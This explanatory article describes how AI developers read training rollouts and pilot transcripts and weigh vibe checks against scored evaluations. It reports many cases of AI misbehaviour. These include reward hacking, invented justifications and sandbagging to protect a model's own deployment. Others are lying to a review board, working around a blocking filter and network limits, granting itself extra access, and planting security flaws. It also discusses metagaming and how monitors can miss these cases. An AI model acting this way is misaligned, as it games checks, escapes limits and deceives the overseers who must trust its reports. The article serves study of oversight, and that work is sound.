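# How AI developers read model samples during training and weigh vibe checks before release

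## What is read during a training run, and what a vibe check is

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, read some of what a new model writes before they release it, including while it is still being trained. Staff look through the model's attempts at training tasks, put their own questions to unfinished versions, and hear from colleagues who have begun using those versions for daily work. The companies also run automated tests that score a model's behavior. Scores are far easier to repeat and compare than readers' impressions, but companies still read the output because people sometimes notice a fault that nobody had thought to test for. Developers call it a vibe check when someone forms an opinion of a model by using it and reading its answers, without a fixed score.

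### How training produces text to read

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 with a system card, the report on a model's abilities and risks that a developer publishes with it. According to the *System Card* (2026), the pretraining collection combined public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a document but has not yet learned to behave as an assistant.

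Post-training teaches it that. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on a faulty ChatGPT update, describes the two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, the developer's software rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. For ChatGPT, the rating combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

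Much reinforcement learning now uses tasks longer than a single answer. Epoch AI, a research organization, describes a cycle in which the model receives a task and a set of actions it may take, such as running code, and a grader scores its attempts. Training then uses the scores to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The task, its tools and its scoring method make up an environment. The grader may be a simple program or another language model with a list of criteria. One complete attempt, including the reasoning, the tool calls and the answer, is a rollout (Anthropic says "episode"), and its written record is a transcript. The reasoning text before the answer is the chain of thought.

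Suppose a model is asked to repair a program. The environment supplies the broken code and a terminal, and the grader runs a set of tests on what the model submits. If the model deletes the failing test instead of repairing the program, a poorly designed grader gives it full marks. Getting a high score through a loophole like this is called reward hacking. Anthropic found some cases in which Claude Opus 5 edited or deleted tests during training.

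During a run, the developer periodically saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, or a "snapshot" in Anthropic's documents. Staff can load a checkpoint and talk to it while training continues.

### Rollouts

Reinforcement learning generates rollouts whether or not anyone reads them, and Anthropic calls them the most abundant source of data on a new model's behavior when its staff are first getting to know it. Each rollout also has a score, so a reader can see whether training encouraged the behavior, which an ordinary conversation would not show. In one coding session from the training of Claude Opus 5, a user had asked only for an explanation, but the model fixed a bug it found in its own earlier work and added six tests. Anthropic notes that this rollout earned no reward.

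*The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, built SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. SmolLM3 has one mode that reasons at length and another that answers directly. When the team applied reinforcement learning to the direct mode, using math problems with known answers, both the reward and the length of the answers went up. The team read the answers and found long chains of thought full of "Wait" and repeated checks of the same arithmetic. The direct mode had become very similar to the reasoning mode, because reasoning at length was a reliable way to score. The length curve alone would have raised suspicion, but the team had to read the answers to find out what the extra text was.

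Training curves would not reveal the problem in one rollout that Anthropic published from the training of Claude Opus 5. The task was a multiple-choice puzzle about a cube net, the flat pattern of squares that folds into a cube, with diagonal lines on the faces. In its chain of thought, the model called this a classic problem, recalled that the typical answer was B, and chose B because the net was unclear. It did not work through the folding or compare the options there. Yet its answer to the user explained that the diagonals must meet end to end when the net folds, and that only B keeps them consistent along the shared edges.

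A grader that checks only the letter cannot distinguish this rollout from an honest solution. Anthropic does not say whether B was correct. If it was, and the grader checked nothing else, training rewarded both the guess and the invented justification for it. A user who sees only the answer cannot tell the difference either. The problem is a mismatch between two parts of the transcript, so a reader has to look at both to find it.

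There is little reason to doubt Anthropic's interpretation, because the model wrote that it was going by what the answer to such problems typically is. Still, a chain of thought is not a full record of a model's computation, so missing steps do not strictly prove that no analysis took place. The puzzle was not an isolated case. Anthropic's review of training relied on model-written summaries of rollouts, and it describes overconfident answers that the reasoning could not support as the clearest concerning pattern. Most of the cases involved mathematics.

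Rollouts cover only the tasks that the developer has built environments for, and they show only how the model behaves when a grader is scoring its work.

### Answers to prompts that staff choose

A person who loads a checkpoint can ask it anything, which can reveal problems that test scores don't show. An early version of Hugging Face's SmolLM3 had acceptable test scores but ignored requests from staff to play a character, such as a pirate. They had put these requests in the system message, which holds the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. A bug in the code that prepared the training data had blanked the system message in every sample, so the model had never learned to follow custom instructions there.

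The test scores did not change when the team fixed the bug, so comparing scores from before and after the repair would not have revealed it. An earlier model in the same family had answered greetings like "How are you?" with equations because its fine-tuning data contained too much science, and the team again noticed by chatting with it. Both problems arose in supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates existing answers and produces no rollouts to read, so someone had to try the model to find the faults.

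Staff can also give the same prompt to successive checkpoints and watch the answer change, which is hard to do with rollouts because the tasks keep changing. The weakness of this method is that it depends on what people think to ask. A week of sensible questions about history might have missed the bug that the pirate exposed. Developers widen the range of questions by automating part of the work. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic drew up about 1,600 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten, and had another model conduct the conversations.

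### Transcripts and reports from pilot use

In pilot use, staff or selected partners work with an unreleased checkpoint and report what they see. They use it on their own files and in their usual way, in conversations long enough for its mannerisms to become annoying. Staff who piloted Claude Opus 5 told Anthropic that it made overconfident claims, often followed by theatrical retractions, and that it could sound condescending, especially in earlier snapshots. Outside users complained that it sometimes did less than they had asked. A test that scores one answer to one question will not catch the retractions, because they depend on an earlier claim.

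Developers can also find things in the logs of such use that no user mentions. Anthropic monitors its internal traffic, which includes some test sessions as well as ordinary work, and found a case where a filter had mistakenly blocked a code change by an intermediate snapshot of Claude Opus 5. The model ran a copy of the filter locally and tested parts of the input on it until it found what was triggering the filter and worked around it. An environment might reproduce that situation, but only if someone had thought of it first.

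However, Anthropic says some of the feedback from pilot use did not match the trends it found when it tried to quantify the same behavior. Users can give a memorable bad session more weight than its frequency justifies.

### The vibe check and the scored evaluation

OpenAI explained in its May 2025 post-mortem what its staff mean by a vibe check. Before each launch, internal experts spend significant time interacting with the new model as a "human sanity check" for problems that automated tests and A/B tests might miss. (In an A/B test, some users get the new model and others the old one, and the developer compares their reactions.) The experts ask themselves whether the model's answers feel helpful, respectful and in keeping with the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI published a first draft of it with *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024).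 The company concedes that the checks also involve "judgment and taste".

Ordinary users do much the same. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers for *From Feelings to Metrics* and found that 82% had vibe-tested a model and 86% had come across one that felt significantly different from its benchmark scores. Since the volunteers came from social media and nearly all used AI daily, the figures are weak evidence about the general public. The paper more usefully defines a vibe test as one in which the evaluator adapts both what to ask and how to judge the reply.

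The researchers then tested how much that freedom matters, using coding problems and language models as judges. In one pairing, GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the judges took a beginner's point of view. The win rate was 9% with the original prompts, 94% with prompts rewritten to suit that beginner, and 8% with a control rewrite. The judges' point of view stayed the same, so the preference reversed because the prompts had changed. No human beginners took part, so the size of the swing may not carry over to people. The result is still a reason to ask who performed a vibe check, and with what prompts, before relying on the verdict.

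A scored evaluation does not allow this freedom. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an evaluation as a test that gives an AI system an input and applies grading logic to its output. Each task has defined inputs and success criteria, and a good task is one on which two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict. A scored evaluation differs from a vibe check because its criteria don't change, so a person who marks answers against a fixed rubric is carrying out a scored evaluation.

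Developers can assess the same subject with a vibe check or a formal test. In a vibe check, an expert may judge whether the model seems to follow the Model Spec, and OpenAI has also built a test of compliance with it. At least one researcher reviewed every prompt in the test. To check the rubrics, the team wrote hypothetical responses, had people label each one compliant or not, and compared those labels with the rubrics' verdicts. This work produces a number that another team can reproduce, but it also limits the test to what its designers chose in advance to measure.

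The other advantage of scoring is repetition. A model's output varies between attempts. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row, so someone who casually tries it three times may well see no failure. An automated test can run the task a hundred times. Vibe checks are better suited to faults that show in almost every answer, such as a grating tone, than to occasional ones.

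Neither method is automatically a gate, which is a condition that a model must meet before it moves to the next stage, such as internal use or public release. A result can stop a model only if the developer's rules allow it to. At OpenAI in the spring of 2025, safety evaluations could block a launch. The company also tested for hallucination and deception, but mostly to track progress. Vibe checks had no set passing standard, and OpenAI released its GPT-4o update that April although some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

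### What developers publish about their reading

Almost all the evidence on these practices comes from the developers. System cards are the most regular source. An earlier Anthropic card also had sections on pilot use and training data review, so releases can be compared. Post-mortems examine a single decision in more depth, but companies write them only after a public failure. Developers are frankest in their training playbooks. Hugging Face admits in its own that one of the planned tests was not available until a few days before release. That playbook covers SmolLM3, however, which is a small model, and its team's habits may not work at the scale of a frontier laboratory. Some further evidence comes from interviews with staff and from run logs, the dated notes that engineers keep during training.

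In an unusual check, Anthropic gave another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, access to many internal discussions and asked it to look for misrepresentations in a near-final draft of the alignment section of Claude Opus 5's system card. Mythos 5 judged the draft honest overall, but objected that the part on pilot use understated internal measurements of how often Opus 5 made confident claims that it later withdrew. Anthropic says it made revisions in response. It also told Mythos 5 that it did not want to disclose competitively sensitive information, which may well include how a training run is organized day to day.

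Anthropic reports that experts manually reviewed hundreds of transcripts for the Opus 5 assessment, and that the work as a whole took many person-days. Developers mostly do not publish who reads samples and when, any quota of rollouts per day or per environment, or the rule for when a reader's concern must reach someone who can stop the run.

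## When samples are read over the course of a run

A fault in training is easier to fix the earlier someone finds it. If an engineer finds a loophole in a grader before training starts, they can close it and the model never learns to use it. A few weeks later, the developer also has to train the model out of using it. Anthropic has described several stages of its review for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to a limited group of partners in April 2026, and accounts from smaller developers cover some of what that description leaves out.

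### Environments, before training

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which accompanied Mythos Preview, describes a review of environments before training. The review is meant to find openings for reward hacking and prompts whose instructions don't match what the grader rewards. If a prompt forbids changes to the tests but the grader checks only that they pass, a reviewer can find the mismatch by comparing the prompt with the grader's code, before the model has attempted the task.

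Anthropic says the review found many faults, which staff fixed. It has not measured what share of faulty environments the review misses, but some got through. During training, Mythos Preview occasionally got around network restrictions and downloaded data that let it skip part of the assigned task. Anthropic found attempts in about 0.05% of rollouts and successes in about 0.01%. To prevent this, a reviewer would have had to know that the restrictions had a hole and that the new model could find it.

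Developers can catch more faults at this stage by having an existing model attempt the tasks and reading its attempts. Kyle Corbitt, who founded OpenPipe, a company that trains models for narrow tasks, recommended this in *How to Train Your Agent* (2025), a conference talk about an assistant that answers questions using a user's email. Tools often turn out to be badly implemented or to lack access to the data they need, and he finds such bugs less frustrating to fix outside the training loop. His team also had to check the tasks. Another model had written questions from batches of 20 emails, and many did not sound like anything a user would ask, so the team added a filtering step. They then adjusted the grader, a language model that compared each answer with a reference answer, until they were satisfied with what it counted as correct.

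Anthropic ran a separate check for environments that might encourage a model to seek power. The check covered whether an environment pushed the model toward goals beyond the immediate task, and whether gaining resources or influence would help the model score well. No environment rated highly, and staff who read the highest-rated ones found nothing concerning. Reading only the highest-rated environments saves time, but staff who do this will miss any dangerous environment that was wrongly rated low.

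Some faults are hard to see in either the task or the rollout. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning rollouts, a technical error gave the reward code access to the chain of thought. Anthropic generally avoids this because grading a model's reasoning can change how it reasons and make later tests of its behavior less reliable. The error affected office tasks, tasks performed through a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. It had also affected the training of the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A transcript can look the same whether the grader received the reasoning or only the answer, so someone would probably have had to inspect what the software passed to the grader to catch this error.

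### Pretraining checkpoints and fine-tuning data

During pretraining, when the model is not attempting tasks and so produces no rollouts, staff can give each checkpoint the same document openings to continue, such as the first lines of a news report, a half-written function and a paragraph in Portuguese. Readers can then spot obvious faults, such as repetitive text, words in the wrong language or scraps of web-page code. Benchmark scores and the loss (the model's error in predicting the next piece of text) are better guides to slow improvement, because a handful of continuations varies too much by chance.

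A serious bug found during pretraining may force the developer to start again. Hugging Face restarted a training run for SmolLM3 after 1 trillion tokens (the small pieces into which software divides text). The finished model trained on 11 trillion. Developers can sometimes fix other weaknesses at a later stage. According to the release announcement, *SmolLM3*, the team followed the main pretraining with shorter phases for long documents and for reasoning. The long-document phase took 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of the total.

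Hugging Face also said it would share SmolLM3's training logs and intermediate checkpoints, which would let outsiders prompt unfinished versions of the model themselves. Two older public records from 2021 and 2022, Meta's logbook for OPT-175B and the BLOOM project's chronicles, deal mostly with hardware failures, restarts and unstable loss.

In supervised fine-tuning, the text to read is the training data. Anthropic filters this data with the same monitoring tools it applies to rollouts. People can also read a few examples exactly as the model will receive them. Someone who compared a few processed examples with the originals could have noticed SmolLM3's blanked system messages before training began.

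### The first steps of reinforcement learning

The first rollouts show whether the environment works with the model being trained. Readers check that the model can call its tools and that the grader can find the answer in the model's submission. They also check that some attempts at a task score better than others, because common training methods compare several attempts at the same task, and the model learns nothing from them if they all score the same. If every attempt scores zero, the task may be too hard, or the grader may be rejecting correct answers. Reading a few of the failed attempts usually shows which.

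Corbitt described a routine for this stage in a later podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *The RL Fine-Tuning Playbook*. Before training, his team writes down what a good answer looks like and has a grader score a batch of outputs. The customer reads a few that scored very high and a few that scored very low, and the team revises the grader's instructions where the customer disagrees with the scores. The team then trains for perhaps 30 or 40 steps, each a single update of the model's weights, and stops to repeat the scoring and review with new outputs. It typically does three to eight of these short runs before letting training continue for hundreds or thousands of steps.

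Corbitt says reward hacking usually starts to show at this point, because a model quickly picks up any behavior that earns a strong reward. For example, answers may have become far too long because the grader gives long answers higher scores. In his 2025 talk, he described a colleague who was training a model to play Connections, a *New York Times* puzzle in which players sort 16 words into four groups of four. The score stayed low until about step 40, then shot up, and the engineer announced that they had solved the game. When the team looked at the answers, they found that the model was putting every word in every group, because the program that checked the answers never verified that each group contained only four words.

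Corbitt can stop a run to read samples, change the grader and start again because his runs cost only a few dozen to a few hundred dollars. He suspects that when a frontier run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, developers often leave a fault in place and try to correct it in the next model. This is an informed guess about other companies, since his own work is on narrow tasks. If he is right, frontier developers have even more reason to read samples closely whenever they add a new environment to a run, before a fault in it affects the model much.

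### Logs that make reading possible

Developers can read only the rollouts that their training software saves. For example, Tinker, a model-training service from the AI company Thinking Machines, saves three records of the rollouts at each training iteration, according to the company's *RL Training Outputs*. The first is a report formatted for reading in a browser. The second holds the same material, including the prompts, the model's responses and the grading details, in a form that programs can search. The third is a summary file with one line per rollout, which gives its total reward and the length and reward of each step.

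A separate file records the averages for the whole run. If the mean reward jumps at iteration 1,200, a reader can find the jump in that file, sort that iteration's summaries by reward, and open the report to see what the model wrote. Tinker can save the same kinds of files for test sessions, so a reader can also follow how the answers to a fixed set of questions change. Another file lists the saved checkpoints, which the developer needs to return to an earlier point in the run.

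By default, Tinker keeps detailed logs for only four groups of rollouts per iteration, where a group is several attempts at the same task. For the rest, the report contains only statistics on each turn. If a developer trained on 100 groups per iteration with this default, the reports would contain readable text for 4% of them. A developer who wants more has to raise the limit before the run begins. The documentation does not explain how the software picks the four groups, so they may not be a random sample.

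### Readings at intervals

During a run, developers can read samples on a schedule or when a measurement changes. Corbitt did both in an early experiment with Hacker News, a site where programmers share and vote on links. He used about 100,000 stories, with their titles and votes, to train a model to predict how many votes a story would get under a given title. He then used this model to grade titles while training a language model to write them.

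He read the model's titles during training, and for roughly the first thousand steps he thought they were getting better. The model had learned, for instance, that the site prefers titles with only the first letter capitalized. Around step 1,200 the score jumped. He did not know why, so he looked at the output and found that the model was now ignoring the stories and giving every one the same title, about Google laying off 80% of its workforce. The grader predicted a great many votes for that title.

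Corbitt could see from the reward curve that something had changed, but he had to read the titles to find out what. Since the false headline appeared on every story, he would probably have found it at his next reading even without the curve. In a later account, he put the jump after about 100 steps, though he did not remember the exact step, and gave the headline's figure as 75%. The 2025 figure is more reliable because he was showing the audience the graph when he gave it. He described noticing the problem the same way both times. To fix it, he added a second grader that compared each title with its story and gave a zero to any title the story did not support.

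Corbitt concludes from such cases that reward hacking is fairly easy to find. A model that discovers a trick will use it as often as it can, so reading a random sample of outputs after 50 or 100 steps is likely to reveal it. This is convincing for a model learning a single task, but it does not fit what Anthropic saw in Mythos Preview, which rarely tried to get around the network restrictions even in environments where doing so could have helped. A frontier run also mixes many kinds of tasks, so a trick that works in a few of them will appear in only a small part of a random sample.

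The curve may not provide a warning either. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the open research group EleutherAI, scored coding attempts with both a secure checking program and one that the model could fool, and logged the difference between the two scores as a measure of reward hacking. In one run the difference grew about five times more slowly than the reward, with no sudden jump to prompt a closer look. A slow rise like this is a reason to read samples at regular intervals as well as when a number jumps. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the weaker program missed because its tests were incomplete. A count of such cases can help readers decide where to look, but they still have to read the code to tell cheating from ordinary mistakes.

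For Mythos Preview, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of reinforcement learning. Another model summarized them and rated how surprising or concerning each summary was. Several researchers then reviewed summaries and related transcripts "at many points throughout training." Anthropic does not say how many points or how far apart they were.

Besides the network workarounds, the review found that the model sometimes gave itself more system access than the task allowed when something blocked it. The screening tool flagged this in about 0.2% of rollouts. In other cases the model made up missing input data, cited sources it had not consulted, or repeated a failed action hundreds of times. Developers can act on such findings during a run. For a reward hack, Anthropic says its approach is to find and fix the root cause, for example by correcting the reward or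 closing the loophole in the environment.

Anthropic says its monitoring during training had shown reward hacking that loosely resembled the reckless actions it later saw in internal use. Staff were concerned but could not tell how the behavior would carry over to real work, and the company admits that it did not know the level of risk when it first deployed the model internally.

### The last weeks

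Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, after 24 hours of alignment tests, and published the system card on April 7. During those six weeks, people could read records of real work as well as training attempts. Users often complained that early versions wrote dense, jargon-filled technical prose that even experts struggled to follow. Automated monitoring found rare cases in which an early version, asked to look for security flaws in a program, inserted flaws itself and reported them as if they had already been there. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions.

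Anthropic still had time to change the training, so it added several reinforcement-learning environments that tempted the model to exceed its permissions, to delete or damage things while working around an obstacle or cleaning up, or to do more than the user had asked, and penalized it for doing so. In some, the transcript began after the misbehavior, so that the model would learn to admit the mistake and avoid making it worse. The new environments gave no reward for finishing the task, because such a reward might have taught the model to misbehave less visibly. Anthropic believes the final model is greatly improved, though it says these tendencies have not completely disappeared.

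Other faults take longer to correct than a schedule like this allows. Some earlier Claude models resorted to blackmail in test scenarios, and Anthropic says it needed several months to develop a fix. It has deliberately left some other behaviors alone because it has not yet investigated their causes closely enough to design a sound fix. If a fault remains at the end of a run, the developer may have to limit how people use the model. Anthropic advised its partners not to deploy Mythos Preview where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

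Late changes also make earlier impressions less reliable. A complaint about the writing style of a February checkpoint may not apply to the model the company ships in April. So readers need to record which checkpoint they used, and someone has to repeat the important checks on the final one.

### A constructed timetable

In a hypothetical timetable, three readers each read 30 randomly chosen rollouts every working day, spending five minutes on each, or two and a half hours a day. Together they read 450 rollouts a week in 37.5 hours, about the working week of one full-time employee. Over six weeks they read 2,700 rollouts in 225 hours, which would be less than 1% of a sample of 300,000. This would reveal common habits, but the readers could easily miss something as rare as Mythos Preview's successful network workarounds.

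If the run draws equally on 300 environments, the readers will see an average of only nine rollouts from each in six weeks, and one or two from an environment that joins in the final week. The team could therefore set aside 10 of each reader's 30 daily rollouts for environments that are new that week. With ten new environments, that would provide 15 rollouts from each and leave 300 a week for the random sample. The readers should count the two sets separately, because combining them would overrepresent new environments and distort any estimate of how common a behavior is across the run.

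Five minutes is enough to read a short mathematics answer and far more than a Hacker News title needs, but it may not be enough for a coding session in which the model retries a command hundreds of times. If the average rollout took 20 minutes to read properly, the same 37.5 hours would cover about 112 rollouts a week.

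## Who does the reading

A team that can read only a few hundred rollouts a week has to choose its readers carefully, because people with different jobs notice different things in the same transcript. Some readers can also see the grader's score and the raw chain of thought, while others see only the finished answer.

### Readers inside the company

The researchers who build environments know what a proper solution looks like and can compare a rollout with the grader's code, so they are best placed to tell whether a high score came from a loophole or a low one from a broken grader. But they can overlook flaws in their own instructions because they read them as they meant them. Bronson Schoen designs tests at Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models could covertly work against their developers. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he recalled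 typing "layer deployment" in a prompt where he meant "later deployment". Models kept picking up the phrase in their reasoning. He had also copied in the name of a software framework, AIDE, to make the prompt look realistic, and models confidently made up meanings for the letters.

Builders can also be too quick to believe a good score, like the engineer on Corbitt's team who announced that a model had solved Connections. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, says that a "rather opaque cottage industry" produces today's training environments. If so, the builder who knows a task best may work for a supplier and never see what a frontier model did with it.

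Model-behavior designers mostly read answers. OpenAI describes the people who do its vibe checks as experienced model designers who have internalized the Model Spec. They know the intended behavior well enough to notice a small change in tone, and some noticed one in the faulty GPT-4o update. But they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's style. Experts who test a model all day may also use it differently from the public. OpenAI says that at the time it had not focused on how many people asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It also found cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, which a designer using a fresh account would be unlikely to see.

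Alignment teams look for signs that a model is deceiving people, evading oversight or pursuing goals its developer did not intend. They may have the raw chain of thought and a series of checkpoints, so they can track a behavior through training and across environments. They are less likely to spot an ordinary mistake in a field they don't know. Schoen expects the reasoning behind new mathematics to be very hard to follow even if the model hides nothing, because the subject demands expertise. He also says his group tries not to assume that odd behavior is what a theory of misalignment predicted.

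Staff and partners who try a model in a pilot know their own work, so they can tell when a repair is wrong or a report leaves something out, but they usually can't see the raw reasoning. Any reasoning a product displays may be a summary by another model. Schoen described a side-by-side comparison in which the model complained in its raw reasoning that a challenge was annoying, while the summary made it sound exciting. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which interested users could try a model before launch. These volunteers would have more varied habits than staff, although they are probably keener on the technology than most users.

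### How to read a transcript

Much of this reading is a learnable skill. Auriel, who has worked on Google's Gemini models, sets out a method for start-ups that train their own agents in *You never spend time with your model and we can ALL tell*. Auriel recommends reading the whole record in order, from the instructions through every tool call to the final answer, and saying aloud what does and doesn't make sense.

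The guide's example is a coding agent that had to stop a Python library from failing when a variable name contained a forward slash. After 185 messages, the agent submitted a patch and wrote in its summary that it had eliminated the error. The patch passed all of the agent's own tests but failed the reference tests. Someone who read only the summary and the agent's own test results would have thought the patch worked.

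Auriel first asks whether a person could solve the task with the same context the model had. If they couldn't, the task is broken and more training on it will not help. A low score would also penalize the model for something it could not have avoided, so Auriel would remove the task from the training set. If the task is sound, the reader checks whether the model earned its score by comparing the tool calls with what the task required and looking for a lucky guess or a shortcut.

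Then the reader looks for signs of hesitation, such as repeated calls or undone edits. One such sign means little, so Auriel compares at least five transcripts of the same kind of task. If the model goes wrong at the same decision each time, training has probably not covered that decision. Even then, the reader should check again that the model had the information it needed. The reader immediately logs anything they have never seen before, even if it seems minor, because a new habit can become established before it affects the average scores.

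The full checklist has ten points. Several concern omissions, which are easy to overlook because nothing on the page looks wrong. For instance, the model may replace a requirement with something similar, or follow a rule at first but relax it by the fourth turn when a user pushes back.

Auriel's way of sorting faults is less convincing for reward hacking. The guide classes a shortcut that the scoring rules missed as a problem with training, not with the environment. But the scoring rules are part of the environment, and the fix is often to correct them, as it was when Corbitt's model wrote the same headline for every story. A reader who finds a shortcut should therefore check the grader before adding new training examples.

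Ten transcripts usually take Auriel about 90 minutes, or nine minutes each, nearly twice the time the timetable above allows. Auriel calls the guide "very opinionated" and gives no figures on how many faults the checklist catches.

### What long reading of raw reasoning teaches

Schoen's colleague Marius Hobbhahn thinks he may have read more raw chain of thought than anyone else. Most of it came from OpenAI's models. Schoen says he reads widely to learn how a model approaches a situation, and rarely to catch it doing something bad. His group then tests the explanations that occur to them. In one project, a model wrote pages correctly identifying a scenario as an alignment test, then decided that the testers wanted the misaligned answer and gave it. Puzzles like this led the group to test whose wishes models follow. They found that models followed what a grader seemed to want more than what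 the user or the developer wanted.

He has learned to be careful with the reasons a model gives. A long chain of thought may raise one idea, move through 18 others and end with an answer, leaving it unclear which idea decided it. In one test, models could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. In 50 or 60% of cases the model gave five or more reasons for doing so, such as confusing instructions or a belief that the user wanted it. The researchers couldn't tell which reason mattered by reading alone, so they changed the conditions one by one. They found that the model sandbagged only when a good score threatened its own deployment or its capabilities.

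The language itself can be hard to follow. During training, OpenAI's models increasingly used words such as "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade", even on ordinary science questions. Schoen's group first tried to work out what each word meant, but the meanings changed with the context. He estimates that about a third of the uses make sense. His best guess is that the words are shorthand, like hurried notes on a phone, and that nothing in training pushed the models to tidy it up.

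For this reason he worries more about a polished chain of thought than a messy one. Clean prose may mean that training has pushed the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. He concedes that the correlation is imperfect. A model can write clumsily and still cheat, so a reader could not clear a particular transcript just because it is messy.

Schoen says that after reading so many transcripts, it is easy to regard one as fairly normal when any newcomer would find it bizarre. That is a reason to have someone less experienced read some of the same transcripts.

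### Metagaming

OpenAI and Apollo quantified some of these observations in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). They use "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about how it is scored or supervised when the scenario itself doesn't provide that information. For example, a model is metagaming if it reasons about whether hidden tests will catch its trick, even if no hidden tests exist.

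One of their scenarios is the survey in which Schoen made his typing error. The model answers questions about its preferences, and its answers will supposedly determine what a future version may do. It must then send a copy to a safety review board, which will refuse the upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking. In one transcript, the model recognized "a disguised test of deception" but still lied to the board.

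The study followed o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which o3 said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. That share stayed at zero on ability tests, although metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning does not explain the rise in metagaming, because in a scenario about falsifying logs it rose while the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

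People contributed most clearly by working out which words the model used for whoever might be judging it from outside the scenario. It had begun to use "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". A search for "grader" or "test" would have missed these words, and the researchers needed extensive manual review to spot them. They could then have software count the words at each checkpoint, and they found that the words became more common and referred more often to someone outside the scenario.

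The results after later training are harder to interpret. In the log scenario, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write such thoughts down, and the researchers could not yet tell which. In either case, someone who read only the finished model's transcripts would find little to report. In a sandbagging scenario, both rates rose, metagaming from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%.

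OpenAI also looked for metagaming in real use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its coding tool, Codex, and in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in sampled ChatGPT traffic. They checked conversations that had already been flagged, so the figures exclude any unflagged cases.

### Whether readers agree

Two careful people may read the same transcript and disagree about what happened in it. Schoen says the most time-consuming part of an earlier paper with OpenAI was probably going through the chains of thought to rule out innocent explanations for each apparent case of misconduct. If the model expressed confusion at any point, a skeptical reader can cite that as an innocent explanation.

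A team can measure agreement by having two people label the same transcripts independently. The share of matching labels is misleading when the behavior is rare. If each reader flags 5 of 100 transcripts and they flag only two in common, they agree on those two and on the 92 that neither flagged, or 94% of the total. But two people who each flagged 5% at random would be expected to agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. In this example, kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Auriel's method has no second reader, so it can't show how much the labels depend on who applies them.

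Experts can also differ over larger bodies of evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had access to private Anthropic data when it wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic kept out of the published version had several plausible interpretations. Both documents concern how much AI is speeding up research, so they don't measure how often readers agree about transcripts.

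### The case for outside readers, and against

Outside readers are less invested in a launch and have not grown used to a model's habits, but some argue that outside testing usually comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that evaluators often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Testing that checkpoint could not have caught the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which arose much earlier in development. After evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said it might worry more if a later model showed far fewer bad tendencies, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators would need deep access to internal systems to rule that out.

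The main objection to outside readers is confidentiality. Transcripts and training records can reveal how a company builds its models, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some of the information relevant to its safety work could also help malicious actors. Outsiders also lack context. An outsider who saw "layer deployment" in a prompt would have to ask the prompt's author whether the phrase was deliberate.

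Some people concerned about AI safety have proposed a separate organization whose staff would only read transcripts from AI labs. An automated screen would select most of the material, and readers would also see a few random samples. The staff needed can be roughly estimated, though every input is a guess. If a frontier run produces 10 trillion tokens a month and the screen passes one in 1,000, 10 billion tokens remain. If one person can attentively read a million tokens a month, reading them all would take 10,000 people. Software that made reading ten times faster would reduce the staff to 1,000, at a cost of $5 million a month if each earned $5,000 a month.

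The organization could protect secrets by giving each reader a short, redacted extract, but the reader could not then apply Auriel's first test, which requires everything the model saw. Critics also fear that correcting only the faults readers notice will leave developers with models whose faults are harder to see. This danger is real, but a company's own monitoring carries it equally, and without any readers the visible faults would go unnoticed too.

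### The access that evaluators have received

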